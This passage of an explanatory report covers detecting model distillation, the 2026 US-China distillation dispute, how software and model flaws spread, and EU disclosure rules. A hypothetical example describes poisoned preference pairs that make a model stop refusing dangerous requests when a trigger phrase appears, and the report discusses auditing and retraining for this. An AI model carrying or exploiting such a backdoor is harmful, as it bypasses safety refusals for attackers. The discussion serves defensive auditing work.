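In distillation, a student model learns only from text that its teacher generated and doesn't copy the teacher's weights. The weight tests in the last section would therefore match the student to the model whose weights it started from and show no relation to the teacher. An auditor has to look for evidence of the teacher in the student's writing style or in the kind of text to which the student assigns high probability.

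Such traces are hard to attribute to one teacher because most recent models were themselves trained on other models' outputs. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated most of the answers in Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data, so a student of Olmo 3 Think might resemble all three. People also post chatbot answers online and collect them in public datasets such as ShareGPT. A model trained on this material can pick up ChatGPT's habits even if its developer never queried ChatGPT.

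### Grammar as a trace

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on answers from five larger models (two Llama 3 models, two from Mistral, and Gemma 2). They then tried to identify each copy's teacher from the copy's output.

Comparing the wording of students and teachers identified the teacher about as well as guessing. Checking which candidate teacher assigned the highest probability to a student's text was also unreliable. Gemma, for example, assigned low probabilities to summaries that its own student had written.

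Grammar was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house on" became determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teachers using the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech. On students' text from seven datasets, the classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Short word sequences did nearly as well on some datasets and slightly better on one.

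The classifier always names one of the five candidates, even if the real teacher isn't among them. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and each copy had exactly one teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications of these accuracies "a bit unclear".

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that gets much better results by also using an earlier checkpoint of the student, called the reference. The reference might be the base model that the developer fine-tuned or the previous release in the same family.

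The auditor sends the same prompts to every candidate teacher and collects the answers. The prompts don't have to be the ones the developer used. The auditor then measures how well the reference and the student each predict those answers. The measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower loss means that the model finds the text more predictable. For each candidate's answers:

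score = L_R − L_S

Here L_R is the reference's loss and L_S is the student's. A positive score means that the candidate's text became more predictable between the two checkpoints, and the candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. **The numbers in this example are illustrative.**

| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
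| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

If the auditor had only the student, B would look like the teacher, because the student predicts B's text better than A's. But the reference model also predicts B's text well, perhaps because B writes short, conventional sentences. Training improved the student's predictions much more on A's text, so the method identifies A as the teacher.

#### Finding the right teacher among four

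To test the method, the researchers trained 24 students, one for each combination of four small base models, three teachers (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI) and two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts. Each student learned from about 1,000 answers. The researchers kept the 19 students that improved with training and added Gemma 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher, although it had taught none of them. They tested each student on prompts from the set it hadn't trained on.

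The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Plain likelihood, which uses only the student's own loss, got two right, fewer than expected from guessing. Comparing short word sequences worked for all seven students of Llama but only two of the other 12. Llama's answers are unusually easy to recognize because all 200 that the researchers examined had headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2".

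To test significance, Rawat and colleagues counted the prompts on which the true teacher scored highest among the four candidates. If the ranking were random, each candidate would score highest about a quarter of the time. The p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁷¹ to 10⁻¹²¹, and the smallest corresponds to the true teacher scoring highest on all 200 prompts. This rules out luck, but if the true teacher were missing from the list, a candidate that wrote like it could also beat chance by a wide margin.

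In one set of runs, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers. But accuracy fell to 50% when Llama wrote its training answers in a special format. Showing each candidate a few of the student's own answers before asking for new ones raised accuracy back to 75%.

Twelve of the 19 students started from Qwen models, including four of the six whose teacher was Qwen3-8B. Rawat and colleagues concede that they can't easily rule out earlier distillation among the Qwen models, so these pairs are a less clean test than the others.

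#### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

An auditor rarely knows that the true teacher is among the candidates, so Rawat and colleagues also tested whether their method could show when it was missing. They measured the margin between the two highest scores (0.15 in the example above) and counted a teacher as detected only if the margin was significantly above a threshold, after correcting for having picked the best of several candidates. The method also had to identify the same teacher with both sets of prompts.

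They set the threshold on some student models and tested it on others. To measure false positives, they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates and checked whether the test identified another model as the teacher.

| True teacher | Students detected | False alarms, teacher used in setting the threshold | False alarms, teacher new to the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
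| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out long reasoning before they answer, and Llama doesn't. The researchers suggest that this reasoning leaves a much stronger signal, so a threshold that suits one kind of teacher doesn't suit the other, but they can't be sure with only three teachers. An auditor can't calibrate the test on an undisclosed teacher, so the last column is more realistic.

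#### Models from other developers

The researchers also tested the method on seven models that others had distilled from DeepSeek R1: six official DeepSeek releases and s1.1-32B, an academic model. The method picked R1 from ten candidates in every case.

The method failed completely when the researchers used only R1's final answers and left out its reasoning. This matters because OpenAI and other companies hide much of their models' reasoning or show only a summary. However, the seven students had learned from R1's full reasoning, while someone who distils a closed model may have only the visible text to train on. Comparing visible text might work better for a student trained that way, but none of the 26 students in these identification tests had a teacher with hidden reasoning.

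The detection test found six of the seven when the researchers set the threshold using the other R1 students. It missed s1.1-32B, whose margin on one set of prompts was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176. With a threshold of 0.067, which had worked best on the researchers' own students, only 15 of 28 decisions about these models were right. The margin of 0.15 in the example would pass the 0.067 threshold but not the 0.176 one.

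### QwQ, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They describe the results as preliminary and unable to support definite conclusions.

The clearest result is for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference. Among the candidate teachers, DeepSeek R1 scored highest on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next. The dates also fit, since R1 came out in January 2025, between the preview in November 2024 and the final QwQ in March 2025. The researchers conclude that this "raises the possibility" that Alibaba trained QwQ on R1's outputs. If so, R1 influenced Olmo 3 both directly and through QwQ.

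For DeepSeek R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues again call distillation a possibility. They used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, as the reference, so many differences between the two could have causes other than a teacher.

They ran a separate test for o1, which uses special characters unusually often. They measured each model's score on o1's text twice, once as written and once with the special characters replaced by codes such as `\u2022`. The two scores differed by 0.057 to 0.073 for students they had trained on o1's answers, by at most 0.037 for models with no known link to o1, and by 0.937 for R1.

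R1's gap is oddly large, more than ten times that of any known student of o1. The choice of reference model may explain some of this. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was 0.83 when the reference was the very old GPT-2 XL, but 0.32 when it was GPT-OSS-20B. A distant reference evidently inflates the gap, perhaps because newer models handle special characters better in general.

GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier checkpoint, and the researchers call their conclusion about it "highly uncertain". R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers, but both may have learned from o1. OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-OSS, so o1 is a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. In this case, the method can't distinguish a teacher from other models that learned from it.

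OpenAI employs one of the researchers and helped fund the study, which is a reason to want an independent replication of the R1 result. However, the code is public, and the team also reported an awkward finding about OpenAI's model.

### When the student has had more training

The method requires a reference model, an earlier checkpoint that is similar to the student but hasn't learned from the teacher. In one trial with GPT-OSS as the teacher, using a reference without instruction tuning reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. The auditor also needs token probabilities from the student and the reference, which anyone can compute for open-weight models, but needs only text from the candidate teachers. Rawat and colleagues assume that the student had one teacher and that supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers was the last stage of training. They don't know which model the test would identify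 if one teacher wrote the data and another rephrased it.

Many released models do not meet the last assumption. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 models that various groups had made from two of DeepSeek's R1 students, mostly by reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, SCOUT, again uses grammar and needs only text. It counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in each candidate teacher's answers and discards those that all the candidates use about equally. It then checks whether the student resembles one candidate more than the other candidates usually resemble that candidate.

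The table shows how many of the 12 models each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts.

| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference method, with the checkpoint from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Reference method, with the R1 student as the reference | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

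In the middle row, the auditor uses the model's immediate parent as the reference, which is an easy mistake to make on the Hub. If the parent had already learned from R1, subtracting its loss removes the evidence.

SCOUT made no errors in this part of the study, but the test covered only one teacher and two closely related parents, and the method had to choose a candidate every time. A separate test on two groups of 19 newly fine-tuned students allowed it to give no answer. It detected the teacher of 18 students in the group trained on mathematics and 15 in the group trained on conversations. When the researchers removed the true teacher, it did not identify any other model as the teacher.

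It does much worse when the list includes close relatives of the teacher. Further supervised fine-tuning on other text can also erase the traces of an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use", and the same caution applies to a negative result from any of these tests.

### Teachers that only ranked answers

SCOUT shows that traces of imitation can survive preference tuning, but not that anyone can identify a model that contributed only to the preference data.

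In the running example, the parent model `open-7b-chat` would be an ideal reference for `helper-7b-dpo`. But DPO only has to widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, which it can do while making both less likely. Since one model wrote both answers to each prompt, that model's score in Rawat and colleagues' test could be close to zero or negative. `helper-7b-dpo` might still pick up some of that model's style, but the study doesn't cover this case.

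The judge is even harder to identify because it contributed no text. If a model was tuned with UltraFeedback, even a perfect text-based test would point mainly to the models that wrote the answers, not to GPT-4 as their judge.

An auditor might adapt the reference method. They could collect pairs of answers by unrelated models, have several candidate judges choose the better answer in each pair, and keep the pairs on which the judges disagree. If tuning had raised the probability of judge A's choices relative to judge B's in 600 out of 1,000 such pairs, A would be the better guess. This suggested method would probably identify a type of preference more often than a particular judge, since many judges learned from the same preference data.

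### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

These methods appeared during a political fight over distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to copy their models through distillation. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the law and security site Lawfare. Google cited an attack with 100,000 queries to Gemini. In April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that distillation let these entities release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

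In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several AI experts complained that the officials had given no evidence, and argued that using a model's outputs isn't theft because nobody holds copyright in them. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that his company must have set a world record.

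Fifteen days is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but his reply doesn't settle the matter, because a developer can add a round of fine-tuning shortly before release. The student models in Rawat and colleagues' experiments needed only 1,000 answers. It is unclear whether such late fine-tuning could account for much of K3's ability.

#### The September advisory

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory about Chinese developers' distillation of American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. They say the companies spread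 their requests over many providers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. They also repeat the claim about Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and say that Moonshot used GPT-4o's outputs to train Kimi K2.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the American models involved and the skills the companies were after. It provides no account logs or tests on the Chinese models to support these entries, so outsiders can check little beyond the dates, some of which are puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released one of the 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September 2025, eight months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the period wrong. DeepSeek's list also leaves out o1, the OpenAI model that Rawat and colleagues ranked near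 the top for R1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights anyone can download.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object to its scale and to how the companies got access, neither of which can be established by testing a finished model.

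#### What the outputs suggest

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in October, provides independent evidence about some of these companies' models. The researchers trained a separate version of a small language model to imitate each of the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. They attribute a text to the family whose version predicts it best, after adjusting for how well each version predicts text from unrelated models. The method identified the right family for all six models with known teachers, attributing 63% to 94% of each model's texts to that family.

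They then tried it on models whose developers haven't reported a teacher from these families.

| Model | Developer | Closest family | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | MiniMax | Claude | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot | Claude | 85.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.AI | Claude | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GPT | 90.6% |

All four developers are on the agencies' list, but Grok-4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, and four South Korean models also resembled GPT most, and the advisory treats Grok as a victim of distillation. The test compares each model with only three families, so every model has to be closest to one of them. As a check, the researchers measured how often none of the three versions predicted a text better than the original small model did. This happened with 68% and 75% of the texts from two models with no reported link to the three families, but with at most 0.4%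 of those from the recent Chinese models. Both comparison models date from 2024, though, so the difference may partly reflect how much chatbot text has entered training data since then. Ko and colleagues speak only of resemblance and don't assume that any of these developers used distillation.

Account records can show that somebody requested millions of answers, and perhaps who it was, but not what that person did with them. According to the advisory, for example, MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary programming as well as for distillation.

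An American company could connect the two kinds of evidence if the suspected student has open weights. The company has the exact answers it sent to the suspicious accounts, and it can have the same version of its model answer the same prompts again. If the student never trained on the original answers, it should assign the two sets equal probabilities on average. If it consistently assigned higher probabilities to the originals, that would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on them. The company could then let an independent auditor repeat the comparison without publishing its customers' data.

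## How known flaws spread through software and through models

One reason to trace a model's ancestors is to find out whether it shares their flaws. Software developers have the same worry about the packages they build on and have a well-tested routine for handling it. That routine works quite well for flaws in a model's files, but only parts of it work for flaws in what a model has learned.

### How a program acquires a flaw

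A program's direct dependencies are the packages its developer chose to include, and its transitive dependencies are the packages those need in turn. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `dom-typer`, a package on npm, the main repository for JavaScript. It depends directly on `@babel/polyfill`, which brings in two more packages. Any flaw in those two is brought in with them, though the developer of `dom-typer` may never have heard of either package.

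Robinson and colleagues looked up the dependencies of about 1.08 million npm packages, and 21.6% of the packages had at least one dependency with a known flaw. They found 1,515 flaws in total, and the 23 most common accounted for half of all cases.

Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, studied 4.1 million releases on the main repository for Java. Only 1% had a known flaw of their own, but another 46.8% had one somewhere among their dependencies. That share is probably higher than the npm figure partly because it includes old releases, while the npm study covered each package's current version. On average, a flawed Java package had about 18,000 releases that depended on it directly and 143,000 that were two steps away.

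How quickly a fix spreads depends on how developers specify versions. On npm, they often accept a range, such as any later release in the 2.x series, so the next build automatically picks up a fix, or a new flaw. Java developers usually name one exact version, so a fix moves up the dependency chain only when the maintainers at each level publish an update.

### Log4j

On December 9, 2021, the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to write log messages. An attacker who got a certain string into a log could make the server run any code they chose. A week later, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central that depended on Log4j, over 8% of the total, but the corrected figure was just over 17,000, or 4%. The first count was too high because the official record had named two parts of Log4j when only one was flawed. Even 4% was exceptional, since the median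 flaw on Maven Central affects less than 0.1% of packages.

In the original count, only about 7,000 packages depended on Log4j directly. For more than 80% of the affected packages, it was at least two levels down the dependency chain, and often five. Developers fixed about 13% of the affected packages in the first week, but many of the others had to wait for an update to a package they depended on.

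According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13% of those downloads still had the flaw, almost four years after the fix. For flawed packages in general, a safer version already existed for about 95% of downloads. Sonatype sells tools for managing dependencies, so it has a reason to emphasize avoidable risk, but that probably doesn't account for the Log4j figure.

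### Containing a flaw and being exposed to it

A program can contain flawed code without ever running it. For example, it might use a library to read dates when the flaw is in the part that reads images. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, measured how often this happens on Maven. For each flaw, they identified the functions the patch changed, mapped which functions call which, and searched for a path from a package's own code to one of the changed functions.

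About 1.1 million of the 3 million releases studied had a flawed package among their dependencies, but only 1.2% of those could reach the flawed code. A company that relied only on a list of components would get more than 80 warnings for each real exposure. However, the map of function calls can miss some unusual kinds of call, and a developer may start using the flawed function later. The analysis took about two months on a powerful server, so few companies would repeat it for every product.

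### From identifier to patch

The usual response to a newly discovered flaw has five steps:

1. An organization authorized by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives the flaw a public identifier. The Log4j flaw is CVE-2021-44228. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, many of these organizations are suppliers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products.
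2. The organization publishes a record of the flaw. The supplier or a security database issues an advisory with the affected versions, the severity and the first fixed version.
3. Companies search their SBOMs for the affected versions.
4. For each product that matches, the supplier issues an exploitability statement, often in a format called VEX. It declares the product affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation.
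5. Developers install the patched version, or their next build picks it up.

At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names make it hard to match a flaw to the products that contain it. She recommended putting package URLs, a standard way of writing a package's source, name and version, in SBOMs. In April, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, stopped adding severity scores and product lists to every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot that lets suppliers add information to CVE records about how a flaw affects their products.

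Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. That is a good reason to skip the fourth step when the fix only requires changing a version number and running tests.

### Flagged models on the Hub

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for downstream uses of 16,977 models on the Hub that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names, used the `base_model` field to find models fine-tuned from them, and searched applications hosted on the Hub.

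| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | What used them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 children |
| Applications hosted on the Hub | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The rows overlap, and each one starts from all 16,977 models, not just the 3,757 that appear in public code. The number of children is probably too low because most uploaders leave `base_model` blank.

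A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone is in danger. The most frequently referenced model, for example, is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The researchers checked how 1,156 non-test Python files loaded the models in the most relevant software frameworks. In 553 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger its flaw, without an explicit safeguard. Some of these may be harmless, because recent versions of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, turn on a safeguard by default. But none of the recurring patterns in the code included a check on where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

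#### A sentiment classifier and its 24 children

The study's main example, `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, classifies text as positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its weights are in a file format based on pickle, Python's method for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone loads it. The model's name appears in 449 code repositories and 82 applications on the Hub.

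Only four of its 24 fine-tuned children had moved to safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code. The other 20 kept the older format.

A child that keeps its parent's file format doesn't necessarily keep malicious code, however. Fine-tuning software loads the parent and then writes a new file, so code hidden in the parent's weight file could run on the developer's computer but normally wouldn't end up in the child. Several of the children triggered warnings about the code that their files import, but nobody had scanned most of them. The study's total of 419 children counts models that descend from flagged ones, whether or not they are unsafe themselves. Only 43 of the 419 were on Protect AI's list.

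#### Flaws in the file and flaws in the training

Nearly all of this concerns file formats and code. Protect AI's categories include backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model's architecture that alter its answers when a trigger appears, but none of the 289 flagged models in the closer analysis had one. Their flaws were in how the files load or in unsafe operations that run along with the model.

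These flaws have little to do with alignment, since a dangerous file can contain a well-behaved chatbot and a safetensors file can contain a model trained to deceive its users. The remedies also differ. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists signatures, isolated loading and bills of materials for tampered files. For unsafe preference data, it lists dataset audits and new tests of the model's behaviour after training.

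The five-step routine works for file flaws because they are software flaws. CVE-2026-4372, for instance, is a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports that an attacker could hide code in a model's configuration file, and the library would run it even with the recommended protection turned on. Both the flaw and its identifier belong to the library, so one library update can protect a user from every model that exploits the flaw.

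### The same steps for a poisoned preference dataset

Suppose auditors find 600 planted pairs in `preference-pairs-60k`, the dataset behind `helper-7b-dpo` in the running example. The pairs teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The publisher deletes the pairs, but `helper-7b-dpo` and its descendants are already in use.

#### The identifier

Security experts don't agree on whether this flaw should have a CVE number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most supposed flaws in models are either software flaws or properties that all models share. An identifier for "this model can be jailbroken" would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA publishes many models and would have to deal with these identifiers, so it isn't neutral, but the argument about jailbreaks is sensible.

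This argument is much weaker for planted data, which is specific to certain models and which a developer can remove before retraining. NVIDIA accepts that deliberately poisoned models may be an exception, but it has in mind an identifier for a particular weight file. If 50 developers had used a poisoned dataset, their models might need 50 identifiers, when one for the dataset would be more useful. The exception also wouldn't cover accidental flaws, such as the roughly 2,000 poor answers in UltraFeedback that had the maximum score.

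Others think such flaws don't belong in the existing CVE system. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a separate global database because the CVE system, it argues, suits fixed flaws in code better than flaws in training data or behaviour. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also considers poisoning outside the CVE system's scope. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the program's AI working group has drafted a guide to which AI flaws should receive identifiers. The draft concentrates on unsafe file loading and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The group believes that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

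#### The affected versions

The Hub keeps a history of changes to each repository, so an advisory could give the dataset something like a version range, from the version that introduced the 600 pairs to the one that removed them.

Affected models are harder to describe in an advisory than affected software releases. Version 2.17 of Log4j comes after version 2.14 and includes the earlier fixes, so an advisory can cover all the flawed releases in one line. A fine-tune of `helper-7b-dpo` and a merge that includes it are different models, often from different publishers, and neither is an update of the other, so the advisory would have to list each one. Package URLs would help because the standard already has a format for Hugging Face models that can specify an exact version of a repository.

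#### Finding the models

A search of AIBOMs would probably miss most users of the dataset, because most of the AIBOMs in Erfan and colleagues' study named no dataset. It would also miss models that the dataset influenced only through a reward model trained on it.

#### Checking whether a model has the flaw

Even a confirmed descendant may not have the flaw. The planted pairs make up only 1% of the dataset, so training may not have taught `helper-7b-dpo` the behaviour. If it did, a later fine-tune may have weakened the behaviour or left it intact. Mir and colleagues could trace function calls from a program to the flawed code, but researchers have no equally reliable way to trace a model's answer to particular training examples.

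Auditors can test the behaviour instead. If they know the trigger phrase, they can send each model the same dangerous requests with and without it. A large difference would be convincing evidence that the model is affected. If there is no difference, the model may still respond to some variation of the phrase, so an exploitability statement should describe the tests rather than declare the model "not affected".

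Subtler flaws are harder to test for. If the bad labels had rewarded flattery, there would be no specific phrase to try, and most chatbots flatter people to some degree, so flattery alone wouldn't show that the labels were at fault. The most informative test would be to compare `helper-7b-dpo` with a second copy tuned in the same way on the corrected data.

#### The patch

No fix would reach these models automatically, even if everyone cooperated. Removing the 600 pairs changes the dataset but not the weights of any model already trained on it. The developer of `helper-7b-dpo` would have to go back to `open-7b-chat` and repeat the DPO run. Anyone who had fine-tuned `helper-7b-dpo` would then have to repeat their training on the new version, and so on down the chain. The developer could instead train the existing model to drop the behaviour, which might take less compute, but would then have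 to show that this had worked.

Some derivatives are easier to fix than others. Developers can make a new quantized version from the corrected model without any training. People can load a LoRA adapter onto the corrected parent, although its developer trained it for the old weights and should test it again. Repeating a merge also takes little compute, if someone remembers which models and settings were used. To redo a full fine-tune, the developer needs the original data, the settings and enough interest to pay for another run, and many hobbyists will have moved on to other projects.

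A derivative is therefore more like a program whose author pasted in Log4j's code and slightly rewrote every line than one that depends on Log4j. When a fix requires retraining, its high cost also reverses Nims's advice, and it makes sense to spend time checking whether a model has the flaw before trying to fix it.

#### When to publish

Software maintainers usually don't disclose a flaw until a fix is ready. In the npm study, 83% of flaws had a fix before they became public, and the median fix came 19 days before disclosure. The publisher of `preference-pairs-60k` could also correct the dataset before announcing the flaw, but the models would remain vulnerable until each developer retrained.

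If the advisory included the trigger phrase, developers could test for the flaw, but attackers could use the phrase on every unfixed model. The publisher could tell developers privately first, which would be practical with a handful of companies but much less so with anonymous uploaders on the Hub.

### Notifying descendants

The most useful practice to borrow from software may be keeping a list of who needs to know about a flaw. The Hub already shows which models are declared as derived from a given model, and Nguyen and colleagues found their 419 fine-tunes from metadata alone. An auditor could add models found in papers and training scripts, then compare weights to look for undeclared copies.

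*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests delivering warnings through tagged reports, with organizations subscribing to the tags they care about. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and so could anyone who had fine-tuned that model. Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable records of model flaws that hubs could use to pass warnings on to descendants. Such a warning should distinguish "an ancestor has this flaw" from "this model has it", because a model may not inherit its ancestor's flaw. The list of descendants doesn't have to be perfect, since a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary message and test.

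Hardly anything like this exists for flaws in model behaviour. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, gives each AI flaw an identifier and links related reports to it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. By comparison, NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVE records in 2025.

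A newer project makes it easier to report flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that someone who discovers a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each. It found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors. Its form has six required questions and accepts any kind of flaw, including bad behaviour. The form produces a machine-readable report that the user can send to several developers and databases at once. The 49 experts who gave input on the form's design include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

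FLARE-AI handles reports to developers but not advisories to everyone downstream. Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which they leave to future work. For now, people share warnings about preference data informally, as Argilla did when it warned about the TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback.

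## What the law requires those who modify models to disclose

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish information about their training data, whereas Argilla's warning about UltraFeedback was voluntary, as is the G7's list of AIBOM elements. The EU rules leave out nearly everyone who modifies an existing model, while California's law covers many more of these people but requires less detail.

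### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. They apply to the provider, the person or organization that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Since August 2, 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

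The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and developers this covers. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level.

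Providers of open models don't have to produce the first two kinds of documentation. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, charge nothing for it, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary because, as the European Commission points out, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the law presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

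When someone uploads their model to a site like the Hub, they are the provider, not the site. The rules apply only to models supplied as part of a commercial activity, so many hobbyists are probably exempt for that reason alone. A model can be free and still be supplied as part of a commercial activity.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The guidelines treat someone who modifies another developer's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

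For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose that the makers of `open-7b-chat`, the parent in the running example, trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The developer of `helper-7b-dpo` then ran DPO once through 60,000 pairs, with about 500 tokens for each answer and its prompt, or 60 million tokens in all. **The token counts are illustrative.**

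| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---:|
| Training the original | 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| DPO run | 6 × 7 billion × 60 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The DPO run used about 0.0004% of the original compute. The developer could repeat it 80,000 times and still be below the threshold. If the developer didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ FLOP, about 13,000 times the compute used in the run.

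A full fine-tune trains the same number of parameters as the original training run, so the test depends only on the number of training tokens. The developer would need to use more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Even Olmo 3 Think's large SFT dataset would fall far short. If its 2.25 million examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would add about 0.4% to the base model's training.

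Composer 2 is a rare modified model that exceeds the threshold. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the total compute, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, then Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the original model's, or nine times the threshold. By this test, Cursor would be the provider of a new model in the EU and would have to name Kimi K2.5 in a public summary by the day of release. Cursor could perhaps argue that a programming model isn't general-purpose, since the guidelines exclude models competent only at a narrow set of tasks.

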